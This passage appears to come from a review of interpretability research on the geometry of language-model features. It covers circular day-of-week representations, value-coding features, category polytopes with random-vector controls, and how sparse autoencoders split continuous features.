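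The interventions show that later layers can read the day from this plane, but they don't show that those layers add by moving around the circle. Engels and colleagues also tried points throughout the plane and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle, but a model that treated each point as the nearest of seven days would give the same pattern. Later work also suggests that a model can have a circle without computing with it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim cite a 2026 study in which Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

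### What the order adds to superposition

Some researchers argue that ordered shapes expose a gap in the theory of superposition. Suppose someone has a perfect list of a model's features, with a description of when each is active, but knows only that the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. That person could build an activation space that stores the same features, but would have no reason to put Tuesday next to Monday. If later layers depend on the order, the new space would be less useful to those layers, so the list leaves out something about how the model works. Critics of the theory make the same argument about feature splitting and the groups on UMAP maps.

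The packing argument does not determine the order of the days. On a regular heptagon, each day has a cosine of 0.62 with its two neighbours, −0.22 with the next two and −0.90 with the two furthest away. Swapping Tuesday and Friday leaves the same set of cosines. If the features are independent and equally common, all 360 distinct orders therefore give the same total interference.

The dot products between feature directions determine their shape up to a rotation or reflection, so explaining the shape means explaining the dot products. The shape is often attributed to correlations between features, but this explains it only if the correlations come from the data and a theory predicts the dot products from them.

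Joint activity on single tokens cannot give the order of the days. The days exclude one another, so if all seven are equally common, every pair has the same negative correlation. The order has to come from the surrounding text or from how the model uses the days. In word data, the surrounding text was enough to produce the circle of months, and Karkada and colleagues' model of that circle needs only one number per word, its time of year. A person can therefore understand the correlations through that number, despite the complaint that a huge table of them is incomprehensible.

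Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis in which an activation vector is a sum of many irreducible features, each with its own small subspace, and these subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. The packing argument could then explain how the subspaces are arranged relative to one another, but the arrangement inside each one would need a separate explanation.

### Presence and value

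Prieto and colleagues explain some shapes without relying on correlations. They distinguish between two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a token is the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a city's latitude.

Presence-coding features form a meaningful shape only if correlations and limited space make their directions overlap, but value-coding features form one automatically. For example, if a network stores latitude along one direction and longitude along another, plotting its representations of cities in the plane of those directions gives a map, even if the directions are perpendicular and no features are in superposition.

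To show this, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Given two cities, the network predicted their relative position, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated. The network can solve the task by subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's, so learning coordinates is useful. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

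Their second network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. If each number corresponds to an angle, the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and its counterpart for the sine allow the network to add two angles from their sines and cosines. These two values place the numbers on a circle, again without any correlation between inputs.

Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the learned vectors and measured accuracy:

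| What they kept | City map | Modular addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

In the second row, replacing more than 90% of the dimensions with their average lowers accuracy by only about 5 or 6 percentage points. In the third row, accuracy on the map is no better than guessing among four quadrants. The networks therefore compute mainly with the coordinates, sines and cosines.

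Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape reflects features that are active together. The shape of the months in Wikipedia does, but the shape of the cities in their experiment cannot. Months co-occur in calendar order, and a language model may also calculate with dates, so both could contribute to the shape in a language model. GPT-2's circles look more like a result of co-occurrence, since GPT-2 cannot do the date arithmetic.

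### The space between the days

If the circle of days encodes time as a continuous value, the points between Monday and Tuesday should represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral. The phrase "very early" on a given day moved the activation vector slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this interpretation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activation vectors for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and checked whether the model represents anything along the arcs between the averages.

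Clock times shifted the vectors in the direction that Engels and colleagues reported, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the days.

The researchers then used prompts to be completed with an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector halfway to a neighbouring day along the curve changed the predicted hour by at most about a minute. A step of the same length outside the plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by between one and two hours. The model represents the time of day, but mostly in other directions.

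When prompts left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors stayed near the spoke of one day and moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely. These prompts therefore did not fill the arcs between days either.

For natural text, Gupta and colleagues collected almost 50,000 web excerpts that end in the name of a day. Vectors for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the arcs between days seemed to be occupied. The researchers then put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. Most of the original scatter had come from context moving the whole circle, which doesn't bring Monday closer to Tuesday.

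They also moved the vector around the curve at a constant speed in layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Other researchers had found a smooth change, but they had intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to turn it into steps. This experiment is less direct than the evidence from natural text. Part of the step pattern arises because each day has its own token, and Gupta and colleagues say it is not yet certain that low sensitivity reliably identifies the vectors a model produces naturally.

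The days therefore look like seven separate states placed in a ring. They can still form an irreducible feature in Engels and colleagues' sense, because a straight line passes through at most two corners of a heptagon. If each day had its own direction instead, the other six would have a value of zero along it. Discrete states do not rule out value coding either, since the numbers in modular addition are also discrete and the network still computes with their sines and cosines.

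### Categories as polytopes

Most categories aren't ordered the way the days of the week are. Park and colleagues proposed that the members of a category form the corners of a polytope and that relations between broader and narrower categories appear as right angles.

Park and colleagues' theory applies to the output layer, where each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final activation vector. They first whiten the token vectors, which means subtracting their average and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. A category such as "animal" then has a vector ℓ whose dot product with the vector of every animal word is the same positive number, and with that of every other word is zero. They set the squared length of ℓ equal to that positive number. Adding ℓ to the activation vector raises the scores of all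 animal words equally, so it makes an animal word more likely without favouring "dog" over "eagle".

The right angles follow from this requirement. Making "animal" more likely should not change the balance between mammals and birds, which gives

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal)) = 0

The same reasoning gives

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular part specific to mammals. The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are not perpendicular, because both contain the animal part. As with composed latents, this shared part gives "mammal" and "bird" a positive cosine unless their specific parts cancel it. The theory's right angles thus imply clusters, with smaller groups nested inside larger ones.

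For mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, Park and colleagues' polytope is a tetrahedron with one vector at each corner. It uses three dimensions for the differences between the four members and one for what they share, so it saves no dimensions. Its centre is away from the origin, so the vectors can have positive cosines with one another. Small packing polytopes can look the same, but they save dimensions and are centred at the origin, which limits interference. Park and colleagues' derivation does not involve interference.

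Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

### Polytopes from meaningless categories

Any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. More generally, k points in general position form a simplex, the simplest kind of polytope, whenever the space has at least k − 1 dimensions. Gemma-2B's activation space has 2,048 dimensions, so finding a tetrahedron for four categories is evidence about the model only if meaningless categories do not form one too.

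Golechha and colleagues ran this control with Park and colleagues' code. They made up five categories, each with roughly a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same kinds of polytopes and right angles as for animals. Real animal categories also formed polytopes when the researchers replaced the trained token vectors with random ones. The vectors for joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, were nearly perpendicular.

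Whitening helps to explain these results. Take a vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions. Whitening can make the six vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. If we declare the tokens a, b and c to be a category, its vector under Park and colleagues' rule is the average (a + b + c)/3. This average has a dot product of 1/3 with a and a squared length of 1/3, so it is perpendicular to the difference between a and itself. It is also perpendicular to a − b. Every right angle in the theory appears, for a category that means nothing. (Golechha and colleagues give a similar example with the sum a + b + c. The first of these right angles then fails, but the rule for lengths restores it.)

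Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, far more than its number of dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.022, which is hard to tell from a right angle on a plot. Golechha and colleagues publish plots without numbers, so real categories may still fit the theory slightly better than invented ones.

This criticism does not apply to some of Park and colleagues' other results. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest, which had projections close to the predicted value of 1, while random words were close to 0. The test failed when they shuffled the token vectors among the words. An invented category of unrelated objects should fail in the same way, since knowing some of its members doesn't help to recognize the others. Cosines between category vectors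 also followed distances in the WordNet hierarchy, and shuffling removed this pattern too. The evidence that related categories have similar vectors is therefore stronger than the evidence for polytopes or right angles.

Later studies need the same control. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, both roughly perpendicular to the direction for their language family. Any three or four points would form these shapes. The finding that more similar languages lie closer together is more informative, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart.

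Neural collapse is an independent reason to expect simplexes in the last layer. It is the tendency of networks trained to sort inputs into classes to place those classes at the corners of a simplex. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work that extends this result to next-token prediction. In neural collapse, the simplex arises because the network has to distinguish the classes, not because it is short of dimensions.

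### One shape cut into several latents

Days of the week are discrete, but a property such as temperature can vary continuously. A dictionary needs several latents to cover such a property, and these may look like a group of related features.

The interpretability company Goodfire tested this on artificial data containing known shapes such as spheres, donuts and Möbius strips. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of the work by Bhalla and colleagues, reports that the way SAEs covered a shape varied with the number of latents they used to reconstruct each vector. In what the researchers call shattering, every point has its own latent. In compact capture, all the points share a few latents, which act as coordinates. In dilution, which lies between these, a moderate number of latents each cover part of the shape and overlap with others.

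A circle of radius 1 around the origin shows how much this choice can affect a table of cosines. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can serve as coordinates. At most two are active at once, the reconstruction is exact, and the total activation averages 4/π (about 1.27). Alternatively, many latents can point to positions spaced around the circle, with only the one nearest each point active. The total activation is then just under 1, but the reconstruction misses 3.2% of the squared length with ten latents and 0.8% with twenty. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, which becomes more accurate as the dictionary grows.

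The four latents form two opposite pairs at right angles, like four features in the polytope account. The twenty latents form a ring in which neighbours have a cosine of 0.95, as in the cluster account. With forty latents, that cosine rises to 0.99. All three dictionaries describe the same feature, which can keep splitting as the dictionary grows. This illustrates Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that splitting may never end for properties that vary continuously.

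Goodfire observed dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. For temperature, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the shape, and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other. Each label describes its own latent reasonably well, but a reader can't tell from either one that the two latents belong to the same scale. The opposite latents for white and black shirts in DINOv2 may be similar. Goodfire therefore groups latents that tend to be active together and examines the space each group spans, much as Engels and colleagues did with groups based on cosine similarity.

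Training larger dictionaries is one way to distinguish a continuous feature from a group of discrete ones. If there are only seven states, latents should stop splitting by position at seven, although they could still split by context. If the feature is continuous, new latents should keep appearing between the old ones, and the cosines between neighbours should approach 1. Composed latents can also become more similar as a dictionary grows, so this test needs supporting evidence from the raw activations.

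Gupta and colleagues' experiments on the days show how to do that second check. If a feature is continuous, ordinary text should produce activation vectors between the directions of neighbouring latents, and moving a vector to an intermediate position should have an intermediate effect on the output. Neither was true of the days, even though a smooth curve fits them well. Gupta and colleagues have not yet run these tests on properties that really are continuous, and they name colour as a natural next case.
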